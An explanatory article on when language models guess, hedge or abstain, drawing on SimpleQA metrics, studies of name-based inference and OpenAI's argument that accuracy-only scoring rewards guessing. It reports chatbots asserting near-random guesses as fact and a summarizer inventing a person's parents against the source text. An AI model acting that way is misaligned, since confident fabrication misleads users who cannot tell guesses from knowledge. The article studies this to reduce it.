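# Educated guesses and abstention in language models

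## What a model can say when it does not know

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a large amount of text to continue any passage it receives. When asked for a fact, it usually produces an answer, whether or not it ever learned that fact. Some of these answers are recalled from training, some are inferred from related facts, and some are little better than random guesses, but they tend to be worded with the same confidence. The model can also abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The people who build and test these systems still disagree about when a model should guess and when it should abstain.

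On 11 November 2025, researchers asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a body for people who work in film and television, uses those initials. ChatGPT's reply opened with a remark that the initials can mean different things in different contexts, but that remark did not warn the reader that the expansion was a guess.

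### Where the answers come from

The habit starts in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model slightly to make the token that came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole answer, so a pretrained model has, in effect, a spread of probabilities over the possible answers to any question.

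The spread of a model's answers to a repeated question can indicate how likely its most common answer is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model fifty times and grouped the replies that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. In models fresh from pretraining that answered without working through the problem first, the share of replies that gave the most common answer was close to the rate at which that answer was right. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, they are right 70% of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by lowering those probabilities, and pretraining usually makes such easy improvements.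 The paper proves that a model is calibrated when no such improvement remains. The evidence that pretraining reaches this point comes from weaker theorems and the paper's experiments.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. For example, it could answer every question wrongly and put 0% confidence on each answer. Readers also can't see how confident a model is unless the chatbot states it, because a name with a probability of 5% looks the same on the screen as a name with a probability of 95%.

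Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant through further training on sample conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of reply that earn a high score. At this stage a model can learn to say "I don't know". It can also learn never to say it, since tests that count only right answers favour a guess over a blank. Post-training can also make the model's probabilities less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) before and after post-training, on a multiple-choice exam that spans 57 disciplines. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between the probability a model put on an answer and the rate at which such answers were right grew from about 6 points to about 22.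 The gap grew from 6 points to 11 in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and from 6 to 42 in the small Gemma 3 4B. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when post-training widens this gap, the model usually becomes overconfident.

### Guesses, hedges and hallucinations

A model asked which US television station debuted the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* could arrive at the correct answer, KVOS-TV, in three ways. It could recall the fact from training. It could make an educated guess, inferring the answer from correlated facts with better odds than a random choice. A Canadian programme on an American station suggests a station near the border whose signal reaches Canadian homes, and KVOS, in Bellingham, Washington, is one of the few. Or, with nothing to go on, the model could name some American station, which is a near-random guess. Birthdays are the standard example of near-random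 guessing, because little else about a person predicts the day. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts the odds of a blind guess of "September 10" being right at one in 365.

These routes overlap, since a model can learn part of a fact and fill in the rest. Still, the distinction has some basis in how models work. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates exact fact recall, heuristics recall and guesswork, and reports that models process them differently internally.

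However the model arrives at "KVOS-TV", it can assert the answer flatly, hedge it with words that mark it as uncertain ("probably KVOS-TV, since it broadcasts towards Vancouver"), or abstain. The PGGB answers were close to blind guesses, but the model asserted them flatly. Models also make the opposite mistake, called false abstention, when they abstain on a question they would have answered correctly. Few people object to a model asserting what it recalls. Most of the disagreement is about educated guesses. Some people want the model to abstain, some want it to give the guess and state how sure it is, and others want it to simply answer.

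A guess is defined by how the model reached its answer, while a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as if it were known. A model that infers from geography that the series debuted on KVOS-TV, and says so flatly, has guessed but not hallucinated, because the answer is true. If the series had debuted in Buffalo, the same inference stated in the same tone would have been a hallucination.

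OpenAI uses "hallucination" for statements that are "plausible but false". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests developed at Meta, instead defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and allows that such output can happen to be true. On that definition, a lucky guess may well count as a hallucination. There are good reasons to want a definition that needs no outside authority on what is true. But if a true guess can be a hallucination, anyone who sets out to eliminate hallucinations has already ruled out educated guesses, including correct ones.

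### SimpleQA and its three grades

The KVOS question comes from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024 and that much of the research on guessing relies on. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test was built. Human annotators wrote the questions, and a second annotator answered each one without seeing the first annotator's answer. The test includes only questions on which the two agreed and which OpenAI's own models answered incorrectly in at least one of four attempts.

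The test is deliberately hard, so a model that gets three-quarters of it wrong will get a smaller share of everyday questions wrong. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of the questions are faulty.

An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know the answer to that question" is not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because any contradiction of the reference answer counts as an error, even if it is hedged. The rule is reasonable because a grader needs clear cases, but a cautious wrong guess gets the same grade as a confident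 one, and every measure built on these grades treats the two alike.

### One pair of models, several rankings

The three grades give several scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share it answers, rightly or wrongly, and selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it gets right. Net score is correct answers minus wrong answers, with abstentions counted as zero. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses net score as its headline figure, under the name Omniscience Index.

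They also report a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not answer correctly. Unlike the other scores, it measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Other publications use the same term for different quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, uses it on SimpleQA for wrong answers out of all questions, and elsewhere for the share of individual factual claims that contain an error. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions the model attempted.

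Two small OpenAI models from 2025 show how much these choices matter. On SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. (Neither is near the top of the range. Google's larger Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right when Kalai and colleagues ran it in February 2026.)

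| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 48% | 99% |
| Selective accuracy | right ÷ answered | 46% | 24% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |
| Hallucination rate (Jackson and colleagues) | wrong ÷ all not right | 33% | 99% |
| Hallucination rate (GPT-5 System Card, on SimpleQA) | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
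| Hallucination rate (Bang and colleagues) | wrong ÷ answered | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini and answers twice as many questions, but it does worse on every measure that counts wrong answers, mostly by a wide margin. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score about the same when a wrong answer loses only 0.04 of a point, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any larger penalty. The hallucination rate for the same set of gpt-5-thinking-mini answers is 26%, 33% or 54% depending on the denominator, so published rates can't be compared without checking which denominator each publication used.

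None of these measures works well alone. A model could reach a selective accuracy of 100% by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest, so selective accuracy should be reported with coverage. A model that abstained on everything would have a net score of zero and would beat both models in the table. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their index, where a model that never answered would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. The table omits calibration because the three grades don't record confidence. To measure it on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had to either ask models for a percentage with each answer or ask the same question 100 times and count how often the most common answer appeared.

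The table also doesn't show how often gpt-5-thinking-mini would have been right if it had guessed instead of abstaining. A further experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a fair idea. They ran both models on SimpleQA, with baseline figures somewhat different from the table's, and then again with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. Without the instruction, gpt-5-thinking-mini (called GPT-5-mini in their article) got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. With it, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%. The accuracy lead of o4-mini seems to have come from guessing more readily, not from knowing more.

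For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the instruction cut abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5% and raised wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Out of every hundred questions, it answered about 62 more than before, for a net increase of roughly 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. A success rate of nearly one in ten is far better than chance when the answers are mostly dates, names and numbers, but it is poor odds for anyone who has to rely on the result. Some of those six were probably half-remembered facts and others educated guesses, but the grades don't distinguish between them.

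## How models infer answers from correlated facts

Suppose someone asks a model where a woman was born and when her birthday is, and its only clue is her name, which never appeared in its training text. In this invented example, her surname gives a 0.8 probability that she comes from a particular country. About 19% of that country's people were born in its largest city, so that city is the best guess at her birthplace, with a probability of about 0.15 (0.8 × 0.19). Her surname is unrelated to her birthday, so any date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

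| Question | Best guess | Chance that it is right | Chance for a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is she from? | The country where the surname is common | 80% | 0.5% (195 countries) |
| Which city was she born in? | That country's largest city | 15% | 0.01% (10,000 cities) |
| When is her birthday? | Any date | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The model has learned none of these three facts, yet its guesses range from probably right to almost certainly wrong. A guess can be much better than chance and still probably be wrong. The city guess is about 1,500 times as likely to be right as a random pick, the largest improvement of the three, but it is still wrong 85% of the time.

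Models learn to make guesses like these during pretraining, without anyone programming a rule about surnames. For an unfamiliar name, the best available evidence is the information in the training text about people with similar names, plus any other details in the question. If the woman is described as a fado singer, Portugal and Lisbon both become more likely.

The errors are also systematic. A model that always gives its most probable answer will assign a hundred people with this surname to the same country, including the twenty who come from elsewhere.

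### How much a name reveals

Current models achieve accuracy close to the invented 0.8. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models the full names and locations of people on US voter files and asked for each person's ethnicity. The highest accuracy was 83.8%. The standard statistical method, which combines Census tables of surnames with the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods, reached 78.0% even with extra data on names. When Dasanaike withheld the location, the models did almost as well. Little has been written about most voters, so the models must have inferred most of these answers.

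American ethnicity data uses a few broad categories, which makes the task easier. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, set a harder task with 99 nationalities and reached 81.7%. The method asks the model for up to four famous people with the same or a similar name, once among politicians, scientists and the like and once among athletes and entertainers, and then takes a vote among their nationalities. For "Tanaka", the model might list the politician Kakuei Tanaka and the activist Shozo Tanaka, and the vote would go to Japan. This worked much better than asking the model to reason about the name's linguistic features, an approach that struggles to separate Russian names from Ukrainian ones.

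In Inoshita's method, the model guesses from facts it recalls about other people. The guess may also include some plain recall, because the prompt allows famous people with exactly the name in question.

Dasanaike expects accuracy to drop wherever different groups have come to use the same names. No amount of training would fix that, because no method can extract information that a name doesn't contain.

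### Statistics first, individuals later

Models learn what is common in a population before they learn facts about its members. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues showed this with small models trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. The researchers wrote each fact in many ways and tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorized sentence would not help.

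They compared the model with an ideal predictor that knows how common each answer is but knows nothing about any individual. If 5% of the population were born in Shanghai, this predictor would put 5% on Shanghai for everybody. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, equals the entropy of the attribute:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of people who have the value v, and the sum runs over all values. For birthdays spread evenly over 365 days, the entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model has to learn something about particular people to get below this entropy.

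The models matched the ideal predictor in a very short first phase. They then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. They began to connect individuals with their attributes only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the models learned to use attention, the part of the network that moves information between words, to carry information from a person's name to the place in the sentence where the answer belongs. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model skipped it.

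The models began giving confident wrong answers about strangers, people who appeared nowhere in the training data, at the same time as they began answering correctly about people in the data. Until then, they had given each answer a probability close to its frequency in the population, whoever the person was, which is the best possible prediction for a stranger. These hallucinations arose because the models' probabilities for strangers became worse, even though the models had lost no knowledge about them. The models remained less confident about strangers than about people they had learned about, so it may be possible to tell the two apart.

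Names in this experiment had no connection with birthplaces or anything else, so the models could learn base rates but could not infer anything from a surname. In ordinary text, a common surname appears far more often than most of the people who have it, so a model probably learns the surname's associations well before it learns about those people. The experiment doesn't test this, but *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It tied surnames to attributes in the training data and found that the stronger the tie, the more often answers about non-existent people followed it.

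### Separating recall from inference

A correct answer from a model trained on ordinary text doesn't show how the model reached it. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where she was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Earlier researchers looking for where models store facts had treated correct answers as recalled. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* introduced PRISM, a method for building sets of examples that separate these cases, and applied it to GPT-2 XL (2019) and two Llama 2 models (2023). All three are far weaker than current models, so the results are dated, but few later studies draw the distinction as carefully.

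PRISM distinguishes four scenarios. These examples come from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | What the model does | Prompt and completion |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Continues the text without stating a fact | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | States a fact, but the answer changes with the wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (the right answer was Philadelphia) |
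| Heuristics recall | Gives a stable answer that rests on a surface cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
| Exact fact recall | Gives a stable, correct answer that it has probably memorized | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Heuristics recall includes educated guesses from names, but also cruder shortcuts. GPT-2 XL placed the invented Olre Hellspirit in "Hell". It also gave Canada as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, another invented name, apparently because "Canada" often follows phrases about citizenship, regardless of the person named.

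Three tests sort the completions. The first is whether the completion is a fact of the right type, such as a place when the prompt calls for a birthplace. The second is whether the model is confident, meaning that the same answer is among its top three predictions for at least five wordings of the prompt. The third is whether the answer could rest on a cue. An answer fails this test if it repeats part of the name, or if the model also gives it when the prompt describes the name as common in a certain city or country, or when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the name.

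The presence of a cue doesn't prove that the model used it. For the heuristics set, the researchers therefore used names that the models could not have memorized facts about. They took 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names from an online generator, along with invented towns, bands and companies. They checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a large public database. For the recall set, they kept only correct, confident answers about subjects with many Wikipedia page views and no detectable cue.

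They then applied the same checks to a standard collection of 1,209 facts that earlier studies had counted as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. In 510 of them, or 42%, a cue could account for the answer. The cue was the wording of the prompt in 335 cases, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. Only about 478 items had a well-known subject and no detectable cue.

The figure of 510 could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the name check uses the person's full name. A model that had memorized Astrid Lindgren's nationality might also answer that "Astrid Lindgren" is a common name in Sweden, and the check would then flag a recalled fact as a guess. The figure could be too low because the checks miss some cues. They found none in 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects, and a model can't have recalled facts about subjects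 that don't exist. Many of the 510 were probably inferred, but some may not have been.

The researchers also used causal tracing to examine what happened inside the models. This technique scrambles the subject of the prompt so that the model no longer gives its original answer, then restores the network's internal values at one point at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For recalled facts, the decisive point was in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where earlier studies had located the store of facts. For guesswork, the late layers at the last word of the prompt mattered most. Heuristics recall had no single decisive point.

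In a further experiment, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the last word of the prompt. This lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics recall. The last result is odd, since a guess based on a name should depend on that name. Heuristics recall includes answers based on cues in the prompt as well as cues in the name, and the prompt-based answers became more probable when the name's information was blocked. But even for answers based on name cues alone, the drop was slight, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

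Causal tracing on an equal mixture of the three kinds of factual answer gave results much like those for pure recall, even though two-thirds of the examples were not recall. Earlier studies could therefore have reached their conclusion from a similar mixture without noticing.

A small neural network trained on the tracing results identified the right scenario 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. This shows that the scenarios leave different traces, but it's weaker evidence that the network detected guessing itself. Every heuristics example concerned an invented subject and every recall example a well-known one, so the network may have learned to recognize unfamiliar names instead.

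### Words that appear together

Many of the cues come from words that often appear near each other in training text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how strongly the counts of these co-occurrences influence 32 models of an older type, which fill in a blank in a sentence. Retraining each model on text with different counts was too expensive, so they compared pairs of cases that were alike except that one answer was the word that appeared most often with the subject and the other was the second most frequent.

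For BERT-base, a widely used model, appearing with the subject more often than any other answer in the training text made an answer about 18.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Being the most frequent answer for the sentence pattern, whatever the subject, added 12.4 points, and having appeared in that exact sentence added only 3. The test included prompts such as "Safari was sold to" alongside "Safari is a product of". A model that answered "Apple" to both would be relying on the company's association with the browser and ignoring the verb. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers, which the researchers acknowledge nobody can check.

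When the training data doesn't contain a person's birthplace, Elazar and colleagues expect a good model to make an educated guess, such as Rome for Enrico Fermi because the name is Italian. They object to such shortcuts only when the data does contain the fact. All the facts in their test came from Wikipedia, which the models had trained on, so when a model's answer merely followed the counts, the model had failed to learn, or to use, something it had read.

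Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They hid words in Wikipedia sentences and measured how much this reduced a model's ability to fill in a missing fact. For the date of Columbus's death, the words that determine the answer are "Columbus" and "died". Hiding such words from one version of BERT lowered its score by 0.16 on a scale based on the rank of the right answer, compared with 0.11 for words picked at random. Hiding words that often accompany the answer lowered the score by 0.18, and hiding the words right next to the blank lowered it by 0.41. The models did better on facts for which they relied more on the words that determine the answer, so the other words were a less reliable basis for answering.

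### From one attribute to another

The city guess in the opening example took two steps, from surname to country and from country to city. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, found a simple link in the other direction, from city to country, inside Llama 3 models. They had a model complete "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of" for 10,000 different words in place of X, most of which have no true answer. For each word they recorded the scores that the model gave to every candidate city and country, and then fitted a formula:

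country scores = W × city scores + b

W is a table of weights, one for each pair of a city and a country, and b is a fixed preference for some countries over others. A high weight for Paris and France means that whatever makes Paris more likely as the city also makes France more likely as the country. On words not used to fit the formula, its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's own scores. The same procedure gave a correlation of only 0.55 for company bosses and their companies.

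The correlation between two facts affects what a model does with new information. After training on statements that placed a subject in a city, a small Llama 3 model named the subject's country correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance, although the statements did not give the country. When the statements named the subject's boss and the question asked for the company, the model was correct only 4.3% of the time.

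The same link also produces errors. After learning that someone lived in Indianapolis, the model placed that person in India. Its weight from Indianapolis to India was 0.15, while its weight to the United States was slightly negative, probably because Indianapolis and India start with the same letters. The model also placed someone who lived in Helsinki in Sweden. Its weight from Helsinki to Finland was high, but its general bias toward Sweden over Finland was strong enough to outweigh this.

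Even a strong correlation between answers can lead a model to a wrong one. The correlation between a model's answers to "X + 1 =" and "X + 2 =" was 0.93, higher than for cities and countries, but learning one answer never led the model to the right answer for the other. It mostly gave the same number for both.

### Field and era

Most of this evidence concerns places and nationalities, and there is little on fields of work. In the PRISM experiments, GPT-2 XL linked the invented names Nina Schopenhauer and Roch Chagnon with philosophy and anthropology, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. But there were only nine such completions. Elazar and colleagues found that the most frequently co-occurring answer had an effect of about 2 percentage points for fields of work, compared with nearly 58 for manufacturers of products. The effect was just as small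 for birthplaces, though, and models clearly can guess origins from names, so a small effect here doesn't rule out guessing in other ways.

There is even less evidence about how well models infer eras. None of these studies tests whether a model can date a person from a first name that was fashionable for one generation, or a painting from its style. Models probably can, since their training text contains these patterns, but the accuracy of such guesses is unknown. This is worth testing properly because dates are so common among SimpleQA's answers. A model that can infer the right decade will still usually get the year wrong, and a grader that requires the exact year will give it no credit.

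### When a name outweighs the text

Inferring facts from a name can lead a model to make errors even when its input contains the right answer. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied models that summarize articles. One article described Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris, but the summary called Lee "one of South Korea's best-known writers".

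The researchers measured how often this happens by swapping names from other countries into Wikipedia biographies. In one, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara but left the text calling him French. A summarizer built on the model BART wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. It changed his nationality and invented parents who would fit both the name and the article.

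The researchers also tested BART before its training as a summarizer, asking it to guess nationalities from names alone:

| Origin of the name | BART guessed the nationality correctly | Summaries that followed the name against the article |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 14% | 3% |
| Europe | 55% | 13% |
| Asia | 71% | 27% |
| Africa | 35% | 4% |

The better BART was at guessing from a kind of name, the more often its summaries contradicted the article. The rank correlation across individual countries was about 0.8. Memorized Wikipedia facts about the people don't explain the pattern, because names from outside Wikipedia gave similar results, with error rates of 2% for French names and 32% for Vietnamese ones.

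Other training choices made the errors rarer. For example, adjusting only a small part of the network cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. But the errors stayed concentrated on the same nationalities. A summarizer based on another model, PEGASUS, made far fewer errors, mainly because it copied longer stretches of the article word for word.

BART is an old, small model, and newer ones seem better at following the text. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on English questions whose answers depended on the surrounding context, not on the person's name. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by no more than about 1 percentage point. The test differs from summarizing, so it doesn't prove that the old fault is gone. But it suggests that names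 have little influence when the context determines the answer, so guesses based on names are to be expected mainly when there is no such context.

### Recalling neighbouring facts

The models in the older studies had to answer at once. Many current models first write out their reasoning, in which they can produce correlated facts themselves. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The models had no web access and answered 1,000 checked questions from SimpleQA and 1,000 simpler ones from EntityQuestions.

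Reasoning helped all three models on both question sets. With up to 100 attempts per question, it also produced correct answers that the models almost never reached without it. Most of the questions ask for a single fact and have no steps to work through, so the gain needed an explanation other than step-by-step problem solving.

Part of the accuracy gain from reasoning came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off.

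The content of the reasoning also helped. With reasoning off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text.

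Gekhman and colleagues think this happens because related facts help the model recall an answer that it has stored but can't easily reach. That is plausible for the kings of Nepal, but a list of nine kings would also improve a guess, because it rules out nine wrong answers and shows the dynasty's naming habits. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, which probably work together in practice.

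The facts a model generates to help it infer an answer can be false. In one study, a version of Gemini with web search checked each fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Some of that gap must come from hard questions, which make both false intermediate facts and wrong answers more likely. The researchers therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. The true effect may be smaller than these slopes suggest, because some of the rates were based on as few as ten attempts, and random noise in the rates for error-free reasoning lowers the slope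 by itself. An attempt that has already gone wrong may also produce both the false fact and the wrong answer, without one causing the other.

Keeping only the attempts that mentioned some facts and got all of them right would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. However, identifying those attempts required a checker with web search, and such a checker could look up the answer directly.

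## The case for abstaining below a stated threshold

A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will sometimes be right, but readers can't tell which guesses are right. One remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and have it abstain when its chance of being right is too low to justify the risk. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made this case in a 2025 preprint from OpenAI, and then in the 2026 *Nature* article that contains the PGGB example.

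"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining makes certain false answers very hard to avoid. Post-training could remove them, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. The proposed solution is to change how those tests are scored.

### Generating answers and judging them

The argument about pretraining compares generating a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Generating is in some sense harder, because a model that produces only valid answers must implicitly distinguish them from invalid ones. OpenAI's preprint expresses this intuition as an inequality.

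The judging task is an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid answers drawn from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. Any language model can take this test without further training. If there are E possible errors, an answer counts as judged "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as judged "invalid" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of these verdicts that are wrong. For a single question, the preprint proves that

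error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers with individual probabilities above 1/E and the share of the training text those answers make up. With many questions, V is the largest number of valid answers to any one question, and E is the smallest number of errors for any one question.

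The proof covers the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. An error that the model rates above the cut-off makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. The other kind is a valid answer that the model rates below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model gives all answers below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Valid answers account for very little of that probability, because there are at most V of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest goes to errors.

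For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for all the wrong dates but incorrect for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

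A model that always abstains makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. The model puts all its probability on "I don't know", which the training text seldom gives as an answer, so δ is close to 1 and the lower bound falls to zero.

The theorem rules out a model that is both calibrated in this sense and free of errors on questions where it can't tell valid answers from invalid ones, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, but post-training doesn't have to preserve it. The preprint gives the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the OpenAI work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

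The inequality also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one, so a better model can fix this error without abstention training.

### Facts that appear once

For facts like birthdays, the error rate depends on how many of them the training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new is about equal to the share of draws so far that produced an item seen only once. Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two local officials once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of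 being a birthday the text has not yet given.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove a lower bound on hallucination. The bound in OpenAI's preprint extends theirs to models that answer questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If s is 20% and N is a billion, each of the two middle terms subtracts about half a percentage point for birthdays. A calibrated model would then get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong, provided that people ask about the same mix of people as the text covers. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

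The number of facts seen once only indicates how many facts never appeared, and a model can still get the once-seen facts right. The preprint describes a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen, even once, and answers at random about anything else. Its error rate is almost exactly s, so nobody can raise the lower bound by much.

The new bound is also far more useful for birthdays than Kalai and Vempala's, which subtracted 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The older bound was informative only for facts with many more possible wrong answers, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

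In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination relates to the share of facts seen only once in training by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item in a list from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of facts seen once, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose. They then trained small language models on invented biographies and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once.

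The researchers also made some of these models miscalibrated on purpose. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in T5-small's training reduced hallucination by about 40% and left accuracy on direct questions roughly unchanged. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. So miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but only if it is the right kind.

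### Birthdays and birthplaces

In OpenAI's preprint, the bound on facts seen once rests on the assumption that the correct answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the answers to other questions. This assumption matters a great deal for educated guesses. It fits birthdays almost perfectly but not birthplaces, because a surname makes some places much likelier than others.

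Kalai and Vempala made a similar assumption and discussed what happens when it fails. Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model can learn such patterns. With enough of these "predictable eaters", they wrote, models might hallucinate less. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise confines the theory to arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, not systematic facts that follow from rules. Birthplaces are in between, because no rule determines where a person was born, but some places are much more likely than others.

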